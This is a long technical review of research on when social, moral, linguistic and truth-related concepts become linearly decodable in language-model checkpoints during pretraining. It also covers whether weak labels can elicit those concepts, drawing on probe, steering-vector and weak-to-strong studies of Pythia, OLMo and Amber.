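# When concepts become linearly available during pretraining, and when weak labels can elicit them

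## What linear availability and weak supervision mean

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The model predicts the next word at every position in a very large body of text, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce its errors. Nobody labels the text by hand, yet the finished model carries information about grammar, sentiment, facts and many other concepts that people would recognise. Later training can then work surprisingly well even with bad labels. When researchers train a pretrained model on the answers of a smaller, less accurate one, the larger model often becomes more accurate than the smaller one. They call this weak-to-strong generalization.

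The usual explanation is that the labels teach the larger model very little. On this account, the model already learned the relevant concept during pretraining, and the labels are accurate enough to identify that concept despite their errors.

Researchers can test this explanation by stopping pretraining halfway, or a hundredth of the way through, and training the unfinished model on a few thousand noisy labels that mark which of two replies is more harmful. If the explanation is right, weak labels should start to work at about the stage when the concept becomes detectable inside the model. If they work much earlier, that would be evidence against the explanation.

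### Hidden states and checkpoints

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

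A training step is one round of prediction and adjustment. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to examine the same model at many points in its training.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and a learned constant, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. In symbols, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is the weights, b is the constant, and σ is the function that converts the sum to a probability. The language model stays frozen, and the probe can only weigh and add what the model's layers have already computed.

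*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a simple version of the method on 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For each layer, it averages the hidden states over all tokens in a sentence, trains a probe to tell the morally loaded sentence from the neutral one, and tests the probe on held-out sentences. Details vary between studies. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token's hidden state, trains the probe on four fifths of the examples and tests it on the rest.

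Most studies score a probe by accuracy, the share of held-out examples it classifies correctly. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%. Others report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a probe gives two harmful sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies two of the four correctly, which is no better than guessing. But it scores the harmful sentence higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless sentence, so its AUC is 0.75. The hidden states hold a usable signal, but accuracy is low because the cut-off is in the wrong place.

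A concept counts as linearly available only when a linear probe predicts it on held-out examples better than controls do, such as a probe on an untrained model. Chance is often too low a baseline because even random layers preserve some information about the input words. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, probes on an untrained model averaged 58.6%.

Onset is the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy passes a stated threshold. Reblitz-Richardson uses a threshold of 0.70 for accuracy averaged over all layers. A higher threshold can give a later onset. On the sentence pairs above, average accuracy was 0.731 at step 1,000 and 0.942 at step 4,000, so a threshold of 0.90 would have moved the onset to step 2,000 at the earliest. When checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, an onset at step 1,000 means that accuracy passed the threshold at some unknown point in the first thousand steps. *Geometrically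 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses no threshold and dates a concept by the interval in which its probe score rises fastest, on a logarithmic scale of steps.

### The open checkpoint series, and how to turn steps into tokens

Few developers publish their intermediate checkpoints, and most of the research on this question relies on three families that do.

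The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for this kind of study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-12b*, checkpoints were saved at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000, for a total of 154. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the full run covers just under 300 billion.

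The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) saved its OLMo 7B model every 1,000 training steps, though it lost a few of the files, according to its *Model Card for OLMo 7B*. Step 452,000 corresponds to 2 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 million tokens a step. Ai2 later reran the beginning of training for the smaller OLMo-2 1B to save checkpoints more often. Its *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* has 37 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000, at about 2.1 million tokens a step. The rerun started from the same weights as the official model but did not reproduce its training exactly, because training on large clusters is not fully repeatable.

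Amber is a 7-billion-parameter model from LLM360, an initiative for fully open language models. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (*LLM360*, 2023) split its 1.26 trillion training tokens into 360 equal chunks and saved a checkpoint for each. The model card for LLM360's *Amber* lists the checkpoints by number, from 000 to 359, whereas the other two model families label theirs by training step. The Amber team confirmed in the discussion thread *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints* that the spacing is even, so consecutive checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, or some 760 steps at Amber's batch size.

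| Series | Checkpoints | Tokens per step | First checkpoint after training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 154 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million tokens |
| OLMo 7B | every 1,000 steps | 4.4 million | 4.4 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 1B, early series | 37 | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion tokens |
| Amber 7B | 360 | 4.6 million | about 3.5 billion tokens |

The values in the last column limit what can be learned from each series. Anything that forms within the first billion tokens has already formed by the first trained checkpoint of OLMo or Amber, so only Pythia's checkpoints can show it forming. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the readout develops, used Pythia as its main family partly because the study required enough checkpoints around step 1,000. Amber may also lack an untrained checkpoint to use as a control. In *Is ckpt000 the initialized model?*, a user named jasonrqh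 noted that checkpoint 000 already produces repeated phrases rather than pure nonsense. Nobody replied, but Amber has 360 data chunks and 360 checkpoints, so checkpoint 000 most likely comes after the first chunk.

Comparing two series of checkpoints requires multiplying steps by tokens per step, because step numbers alone mislead even within one model family. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists matching checkpoints for the newer Olmo 3 models, where 8.4 billion tokens is step 2,000 for the 7B model but step 1,000 for the 32B, whose batches are twice as large. Published token counts also need checking. Reblitz-Richardson puts the 1.4 million steps of the Olmo 3 7B run at about 10 trillion tokens, but they come to 5.9 trillion at the batch size given in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report.

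The same token count can also fall at different points in training. Step 36,000 is about 76 billion tokens in both Pythia and OLMo-2 1B, which is a quarter of the way through training for Pythia but under 2% for OLMo-2 1B, whose last pretraining step *How2Everything* (2026) gives as 1,907,359. A concept that appears early by token count therefore need not appear early as a fraction of training, and vice versa.

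### Weak supervisor, strong student, strong ceiling

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start by training a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. A larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on those labels and never sees the correct ones. Finally the experimenters train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and the accuracy it reaches is the strong ceiling. The student usually lands somewhere between supervisor and ceiling, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses where:

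PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2.

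PGR suits finished models, whose ceiling is well above the supervisor's accuracy. It can be badly misleading on early checkpoints, where the ceiling may be below the supervisor's accuracy. With the same 60% supervisor, an early checkpoint might reach 55% when trained on correct labels and 52% when trained on weak ones. PGR is then (52 − 60) / (55 − 60) = 1.6, which is above the perfect score of 1 even though the student is less accurate than its supervisor. Plain accuracy, shown beside the supervisor's, is the safer measure across a pretraining run, and Yao and colleagues plot it.

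A student trained on weak labels could simply learn to reproduce them, errors included. Burns and colleagues hoped it would outperform them because the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". Elicitation here means training a model to use a concept it already represents, rather than teaching it a new one. Burns and colleagues also cautioned that pretraining text already contains a great deal of human-level work on the tasks they studied, so these abilities may be easier to elicit than ones that no human has ever demonstrated.

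### Four claims about a concept in a checkpoint

Saying that a checkpoint "has" a concept can mean four things, each of which needs its own measurement: the information is present, it is linearly available, the model uses it, or training on weak labels can elicit it.

Presence is the easiest condition to meet. The layers compute hidden states from the text, so any property that a reader could work out from the words may survive in those states, even when the weights are random. Such a property can be easy to recover. On Reblitz-Richardson's moral pairs, a classifier that sees only which words occur, with no language model involved, is right about 86% of the time. But nothing in the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" marks it as true, so information about facts like this has to come from weights that acquired it in training. The natural test for presence is to train a classifier more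 flexible than a linear one, such as a small neural network, on the same hidden states. Success shows that the information is there, but failure doesn't rule it out, because a better classifier or more data might still have found it.

For a concept to be linearly available, the hidden states must also be arranged so that one weighted sum is enough to read it out. Researchers measure this by comparing a linear probe with its controls. The resulting score can rise during pretraining even when the hidden states contain no new information about the sentence, because the layers have rearranged what was already there. The arrangement matters because the readout is linear, as is the output layer that experimenters usually attach when they train a model to classify.

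Whether a model uses a concept is a causal question. Wang and colleagues stress that a probe may decode a pattern that the model does not rely on for its predictions. They point to earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, who located a concept's direction with a linear probe, deleted that direction from the hidden states and measured how much the model's performance changed. A simpler check is native expression, which means that the model's own output favors the correct answer without a probe. Native expression shows that relevant information reaches the output, but not that the direction the probe found carried it.

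Only training on weak labels can show whether they elicit the concept. Yao and colleagues ran this training on 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with a one-billion-parameter model from the same family as supervisor, and compared each student's test accuracy with the supervisor's. Linear availability makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a weak supervisor's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. For example, a supervisor that judges replies partly by their length might produce labels that agree with true helpfulness 80% of the time and with length 90% of the time. If both concepts are linearly available, a student that fits the labels closely will learn length. Which concept the student learns also depends on salience, which an ordinary probe fitted to correct labels does not measure. Salience is how readily training on few or noisy labels leads a student to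 learn one concept rather than a competing one.

A good result can also mislead, depending on which weights the training changes. If the model is frozen and only a linear output layer is trained, the experiment is effectively a linear probe fitted to noisy labels, and whatever it finds was already linearly available. If all the weights can change, the training may build part of the concept itself. Yao and colleagues describe their students as frozen models with a linear layer in the main text, but as fine-tuned models in the appendix. If the appendix is right, a student that beats its supervisor at an early checkpoint might owe some of its success to the 4,000 weakly labelled examples rather than to pretraining.

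## Probing checkpoints for social, moral and linguistic concepts

To test whether weak labels start to work when a concept becomes linearly available, researchers need to know when that happens. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to follow such concepts through a whole pretraining run, in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They trained a separate linear probe on each of the 32 layers at all 360 checkpoints of LLM360's Amber 7B, or 11,520 probes per dataset.

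### Five concepts in 360 Amber checkpoints

Each of the five datasets has about equal numbers of sentences in its two classes. The truthfulness dataset pairs the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models give true answers, with correct and incorrect answers. ToxiGen supplies implicitly toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, and StereoSet supplies sentences that do or do not express a stereotype about race, religion, profession or gender. The privacy dataset extends ConfAIde, a small benchmark, with examples that GPT-4 wrote and then checked. The robustness dataset pairs film-review sentences with copies in which some letters have randomly changed case, and the probe has to tell the copy from the original.

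On all five datasets, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated for the rest of the run. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, peaking at about the 18th. OLMo 7B showed the same pattern.

The concepts therefore appear early, but the released checkpoints can't show how early, because Amber's first one comes after about 3.5 billion tokens. Qian and colleagues ran into the same limit in a second experiment, where they estimated each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label, meaning how much the hidden states reveal about each. In the released checkpoints, information about the input only declined. Suspecting that they had missed an earlier stage, they retrained Amber from random weights on its first chunk of data and saved checkpoints more often. This time they saw a short phase, over before the first public checkpoint, in which both kinds of information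 rose, and then a much longer phase in which information about the input fell while information about the label kept rising.

Their estimates for the untrained model are close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 58.6% that probes averaged on Reblitz-Richardson's untrained model. The estimator may partly explain the difference, because it measures the similarity of two hidden states with a function of fixed width. If all the hidden states are small, every pair is rated as similar, and the estimate is near zero whatever information they contain.

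To test whether such a concept can affect what a model writes, Qian and colleagues built a steering vector for truthfulness by subtracting one average from another:

v = (mean hidden state on true statements) − (mean hidden state on false statements)

They took the vector from checkpoint 179, halfway through pretraining, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states of AmberChat, LLM360's conversational version of the finished model, at every step of generating an answer. A separate model, trained to judge truthfulness, rated 39.3% of AmberChat's TruthfulQA answers as true without steering and 73.2% with it. A vector from AmberChat itself raised the figure to 69.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised it to 42.3%. Steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 36.6% to 33.6%, and accuracy at recognising stereotypes from 53.8% to 50.0%. On OLMo, a vector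 from a pretraining checkpoint raised the share of true answers from 46.7% to 67.1%.

The vector from the halfway checkpoint slightly outperformed AmberChat's own, but the difference probably means little, since it rests on one checkpoint and a coarse search for the best layer and strength. The stronger result is that a vector from a half-trained model still worked in its fine-tuned descendant. Across checkpoints from different stages, steering tended to work better where probe accuracy was higher.

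Later work found usable directions much earlier in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for character traits from checkpoints of OLMo-3. The vectors could already steer the model about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after some 13 billion tokens. The onset varied by trait, and vectors from checkpoints that still produced poor text could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

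### Four onsets in the first 76 billion tokens

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B allows more precise dating of when concepts become linearly available, because its 37 checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart. Besides the 240 moral pairs, it uses 210 pairs for sentiment, 210 for syntax, and 200 whose moral meaning depends on how the words combine. The sentences in each of these 200 pairs describe the same action but differ in one or two words that are fairly mild by themselves. For example, giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger counts as moral, and giving it to a "wealthy" one counts as immoral.

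The table shows when average accuracy over the 16 layers first reached 0.70. "Word-only accuracy" is the score of a classifier whose only input is which words occur.

| Concept | What changes within a pair | Word-only accuracy | Onset (step) | Tokens at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.96 |
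| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.98 |
| Combined moral meaning | lied "to protect" / "to humiliate" her brother | 0.63 | 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.77 |
| Syntax | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 0.59 | 6,000 | 12.6 billion | 0.77 |

The datasets reach onset in exactly the order of their scores in the word-only column, highest first. Reblitz-Richardson therefore doesn't treat the order as evidence that the model combines words. The moral onset comes first, at step 1,000, when the probe averaged 0.73 in one run and 0.76 in another, well below the word-only classifier's 0.86. So this onset marks the point at which hidden states begin to separate moral from neutral vocabulary.

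A test on unfamiliar constructions gives better evidence for combined meaning. The 200 pairs fall into four types, which vary the motive for an action, its target, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, where almost none of the contrasting words had appeared in the probe's training data. On the finished model, the probe scored 0.85 on average, against 0.60 for a word-only classifier tested the same way. During pretraining, the probe's score rose from 0.55 in the untrained model to 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off near 0.82 by step 9,000.

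This test rules out a probe that has memorised particular words, but the probe could still be detecting pleasantness, which "protect", "safe" and "innocent" share. Such a probe could transfer from one construction to another without combining the words' meanings. The pairs about targets suggest that pleasantness is not the whole explanation, because "hungry" appears in the moral sentence and "wealthy" in the immoral one, yet no construction scored below 0.80. A baseline that averages the meanings of individual words would test this better than one that only records which words appear.

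Two of the paper's more detailed claims go beyond its data. It places the onset of combined moral meaning between those of sentiment and syntax, but in two of the four runs on that dataset, each with a different random seed, the onset came at step 7,000, after syntax. It also describes the moral-word transition as a jump from chance to plateau within one 1,000-step interval. The same probe scored about 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000, so the climb probably took more than 1,000 steps.

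### Why accuracy saturates, and what fragility adds

Accuracy depends only on which side of the probe's boundary each sentence falls. Once nearly every sentence is on the correct side, accuracy does not reflect their movement further from the boundary. On the moral pairs, accuracy rose only from 0.942 at step 4,000 to 0.953 at step 36,000, a span of nearly nine tenths of the series.

Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, fragility, to recover what accuracy misses. It adds random noise to every number in the test sentences' hidden states and finds the smallest noise level at which the trained probe fails:

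σ* = min{σ : A(h + ε) < 0.6}, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here A is the probe's accuracy, h is the hidden state, and ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The failure threshold of 0.6 is ten percentage points above chance. The main analysis uses seven noise levels from 0.1 to 100, and a layer whose probe never fails is given the maximum as its σ*. A low σ* means the representation is fragile.

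In a simple case, σ* is proportional to the test sentences' distance from the probe's boundary. Noise shifts each hidden state along the probe's direction by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If every test sentence lay at distance m on the correct side of the boundary, the share still on the correct side would be Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share falls to 0.6 when m/σ is about 0.25, so σ* would be about four times m and, unlike accuracy, would have no upper limit.

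In raw units, σ* averaged over layers rose from 0.5 before training to 18.3 at step 4,000, then fell to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. Late layers also tolerated far more noise than early ones in these units.

Most of this was an effect of the size of the hidden states. Multiplying every hidden state by eight makes every distance, and therefore σ*, eight times as large, although the concept is no easier to read out. In OLMo-2 1B, hidden-state values in late layers are about eight times as large as those in early layers. Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling each layer to the same typical size, retraining the probes and then adding the noise. The average σ* was then 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The ratio of σ* in late layers to σ* in early layers at the last checkpoint fell from 7.1 to about 2, and even the remaining gap may come from other differences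 in how the layers' values are spread.

Only a fine-tuning result survives. Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on one of three texts: fables and fairy tales, bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in every case. After the correction for size, σ* was 1.37 for the bare statements, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the two natural texts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the fables and the bare statements barely excluded zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91. Fragility can distinguish representations that accuracy cannot, but there is no longer evidence that it tracks development after saturation.

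Wang and colleagues avoided the ceiling in another way, by examining the training signal. At each checkpoint, they computed how a small change in a hidden state would alter the model's prediction error, and measured what share of that sensitivity lies along the directions a concept's probe uses. Their metric, Concept Energy, compares this share with that of a control probe on a logarithmic scale, where a value of 1 means twice the control's share. They applied it to 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

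Concept Energy usually reached its first peak before the probe's steepest improvement: this happened for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves had more than one peak, and some peaks came after the probe score had settled. So pretraining can keep acting on a concept that a probe already detects well. But when Wang and colleagues dated Concept Energy by the step at which half its total had accumulated, rather than by its first peak, it came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. They also caution that Concept Energy does not show that the model relies on the concept.

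The hidden states as a whole also keep changing. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many dimensions the last layer's hidden states effectively occupy in OLMo and Pythia checkpoints. The number drops sharply at the very start of training, then grows two- to threefold, and later shrinks as variation concentrates in a few dominant directions. Researchers fit a new probe at every checkpoint, so each probe adapts to the current hidden states, and accuracy can stay level even as those states change.

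### Untrained networks, shuffled labels and word-only baselines

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) includes a geometry task that shows how close an untrained network can come to a trained one. They gave eight finished language models text descriptions of engineering sketches, which listed lines, circles and their coordinates. One probe classified each whole sketch as having too few geometric constraints, too many, or just enough. They scored it by macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses within each class, then averages over the classes. Guessing gives about 0.33.

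Probes on the pretrained models scored 0.718 to 0.739, and probes on untrained models with the same architectures scored 0.676 to 0.690. Pretraining added at most about five points, so the pretrained scores alone would overstate how much geometry the models had learned. On a second task, in which the probe had to name the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, pretraining added 17 to 22 points. Final scores on the two tasks were similar, so this difference was visible only by comparison with the untrained models.

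The untrained model's score came from the input, which already contained most of the information needed to classify the sketches, and the model's random layers preserved that information. In other baselines, counting the elements in a sketch gave 0.42, and a flexible classifier given the raw coordinates, with no language model, reached about 0.70.

Scores from untrained models also differ between architectures. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches individual dimensions of the hidden state for concepts, and repeated the search on models with random weights. It reports AUC, while the other rows of the table use accuracy and macro-F1, so scores can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

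| Task and model | Chance | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words, OLMo-2 1B (Reblitz-Richardson) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Single-dimension concepts, Gemma 3-4B (*The Signs Were Always There*) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Single-dimension concepts, Qwen 3.5-4B (same study) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Single-dimension concepts, Mistral 7B (same study) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Whole-sketch constraints, eight models (Liang and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

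Mistral would meet a threshold of 0.65 before its first training step, while the other two models in that study would meet it only later, even though the concepts are the same.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a more demanding comparison, between a trained model and 100 copies with random layers but the same token embeddings (the learned vectors that represent tokens before the first layer). On a spatial task, the random layers made the information in the embeddings harder to read out linearly, while the trained layers made it slightly easier. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the copies. This comparison tests whether the trained layers contributed anything, whereas a fully random network tests whether pretraining as a whole did.

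Shuffled labels address a different concern, that a probe with thousands of weights could fit almost any labelling. Liang and colleagues retrained their probes on permuted labels, and scores on the task of naming relations fell by 0.56 to 0.60. This drop rules out flexibility alone as the explanation for the probes' success. It doesn't show whether that success depends on pretraining, because a probe on an untrained network would also do better with real labels than with shuffled ones whenever the input reveals the answer.

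Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of the control, in which every word gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can score well on this control by recognising words it has seen. They subtracted the control score from the score on the real task and called the difference selectivity. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint in both models for two grammatical properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's structure. Both scores rose steadily during pretraining, but word identity remained easier to read out than structure. Whether these properties ever become linearly available in the two Pythia models therefore depends on which control one accepts.

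### How far an onset date can move

Raising the threshold can remove an onset as well as delay it. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, average accuracy for combined moral meaning and for syntax levels off at 0.77, so with a threshold of 0.80 neither would have an onset in the first 76 billion tokens. A low threshold can produce a false onset. The study counts a single layer as encoding a concept if its accuracy is at least 0.6. When Reblitz-Richardson tested six kinds of moral content separately, such as fairness and loyalty, the best layer of the untrained model already scored between 0.625 and 0.75 on each, so by that criterion all six would have an onset before training began. These tests had only 16 examples, and picking the best of 16 layers favours scores that are high by chance.

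The testing method matters as much. At the same threshold of 0.70, the onset of combined moral meaning is step 5,000 in the standard test but step 3,000 in the test on unfamiliar constructions. Repeating the standard test with other random seeds, which changed both the data split and the probe's starting weights, gave onsets from step 4,000 to step 7,000. The results for liberty and oppression were also unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed supposedly neutral sentences that carried moral content from an early version of the dataset.

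Controls can even reverse the order in which concepts appear. For the combined-meaning probe, Reblitz-Richardson required accuracy at least ten points above the word-only baseline. If that rule were applied to all four datasets, the threshold for syntax would be 0.69, which the probe had reached by step 6,000. The threshold for morally loaded words would be 0.96, which the probe barely reached at step 36,000. Morally loaded words would then come last, although they came first by another reasonable standard. The rule is harder to meet when the baseline is already high, because little room remains above it.

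Dating a concept by when its probe score rises fastest avoids choosing a threshold, but the date can vary with the layer and the amount of data used to train the probe. In Pythia-1B, the score of Wang and colleagues' probe for how common a word is rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The average over layers falls between these two periods, when few layers had their steepest rise. For parts of speech in Pythia-410M, their figures imply a date of roughly step 490 when the probe is trained on all the labelled words and roughly step 380 when it is trained on half of them.

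We therefore can't directly compare the training step at which one study finds a concept linearly available with the step at which weak labels began to work in another. A fair comparison needs the same checkpoints and examples, and a control for how well an untrained network or a list of words would already do.

### Where studies agree about the order

Studies from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree that models learn what depends on single words or short stretches of text before what depends on combining distant words. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracked linguistic behaviour through training and found the same order in every run. In the first 100 steps, models learned whether a verb takes an object. They learned finer verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses, which link words across a gap, only after step 1,000.

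*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion without choosing the concepts in advance. It used crosscoders, small networks that learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints, to track which features persist, appear or vanish between them. Features tied to particular tokens or languages gradually gave way to more general ones.

Speech models partly fit the pattern. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) probed checkpoints of Wav2Vec2. Most linguistic probes, but not those for syntax, overtook a non-speech baseline at around step 10,000. In a second round of training, the probes for individual sounds and syllables reached their best scores first.

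Results differ on whether form or meaning emerges first. Reblitz-Richardson found that sentiment emerged before syntax. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that grammatical form emerged well before meaning. In Pythia, preference for the correct form of a word, such as "books" over "book" after "I love", began to grow by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The measure of meaning began to change only after 1 billion tokens and settled after 100 billion. In OLMo-3, the measure of meaning settled at about 2 trillion tokens.

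The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two measures of meaning are very different. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared a word's vector at each checkpoint with its vector in the finished model, without using a probe for meaning. They took meaning to have arrived when the two vectors became similar. But a vector can carry a word's meaning long before it reaches its final position, and a probe fitted separately at each checkpoint would detect the meaning at those earlier positions.

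"Syntax" also covers tasks of very different difficulty. Wang and colleagues date parts of speech to roughly step 490, or about 1 billion tokens, and their probe for subject–verb agreement improved fastest even earlier. Reblitz-Richardson's syntax probe needed 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining. It had to detect errors such as a swapped pair of words from an average over all the tokens in the sentence, which keeps word order only where the layers have already encoded it in the hidden states. In Pythia-1B, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for both grammatical and semantic classification tasks, with no sign that either kind came much earlier than the other.

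Even where studies agree on the order, the reason for it is unsettled. Simple structures might come first because complex ones build on them or, as *Humans and transformer LMs* acknowledges, because simple ones are more frequent in the training text. The order may also reflect the datasets, since Reblitz-Richardson's onsets match word-only scores, and individual words help a probe more in some datasets than in others. Separating these explanations would require comparing concepts that are equally frequent in the training text, using test sentences whose individual words are equally informative.

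## When and why truth becomes linearly decodable

The words of a short factual statement rarely show whether it is true, so a probe for truth needs a hidden state that reflects a comparison between the statement and a fact the model has already learned. Truth should become linearly available only once the model has learned some facts, and researchers can measure factual knowledge and the linear availability of truth on the same checkpoints. Qian and colleagues saw their truthfulness probe improve early in Amber's training, but Amber's first checkpoint comes too late to show when the improvement began, while Pythia's checkpoints start early enough.

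### A gradual rise in Pythia-6.9B

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. The false version of each statement replaces the correct answer with another of the same kind. Each test input contains four statements in a row, and the first three are either all true or all false. A linear probe classifies those three as true or false from the model's hidden states at the fourth.

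This is harder than judging one sentence because the model must detect whether the earlier statements were true and also retain that information. A checkpoint that detected each falsehood but then lost the information would score at chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues also recorded recall and the entropy gap at the last statement. Recall is the share of cases in which the model scores the correct next token highest. The entropy gap measures how much more widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens after false statements than after true ones.

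| Step | Tokens | Recall | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.435 | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 168 billion | 0.822 | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 120,000 | 252 billion | 0.842 | 0.536 | 0.835 |
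| 130,000 | 273 billion | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

At step 1,000, the model recalled almost none of the facts and the probe detected nothing. By step 3,000, all three measures had changed. The onset is step 20,000 (42 billion tokens) with a threshold of 0.70, or step 5,000 (a quarter as many tokens) with a threshold of 0.60. Both are later than the 2.1 billion tokens at which morally loaded words reached 0.70 in OLMo-2 1B, although the models, tasks and measures differ.

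The series is noisy. An untrained model should score about 0.5, but this one scored 0.383. If the test set had 50 inputs of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.06, so a score this low would be unusual but possible by chance. The scores at steps 512 and 1,000 are also below 0.5, so the cause may be systematic. The entropy measurements used matched inputs that differ only in whether the earlier statements are true. If the probe's data had the same design, one matched input could be in the training data and another in the test data, and a probe that had learned to recognise their shared last statement would mislabel the test input. Late in training, the AUC dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 at step 130,000 and returned to 0.831 at the end, so differences of about 0.05 between neighbouring checkpoints mean little.

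A shortage of learned facts does not fully explain the low early scores. At step 3,000 the model recalled 24% of the answers. If it had learned a random 24% of the facts in the three earlier statements, it would have learned at least one of the three in 56% of inputs, and a perfect detector would reach an AUC of about 0.9. The probe reached 0.587. Some of the recalled answers were probably lucky guesses of common answers, which would lower the 0.9 estimate, but the gap is wide. At this stage the model could complete facts that it did not yet use to mark a passage as true or false, or at least not in a form that the probe could detect.

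Because Pythia's score at step 0 is so unreliable, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about untrained models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe, three linear and one a small neural network, on statements about which class an animal belongs to. On held-out statements, the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the pretrained model.

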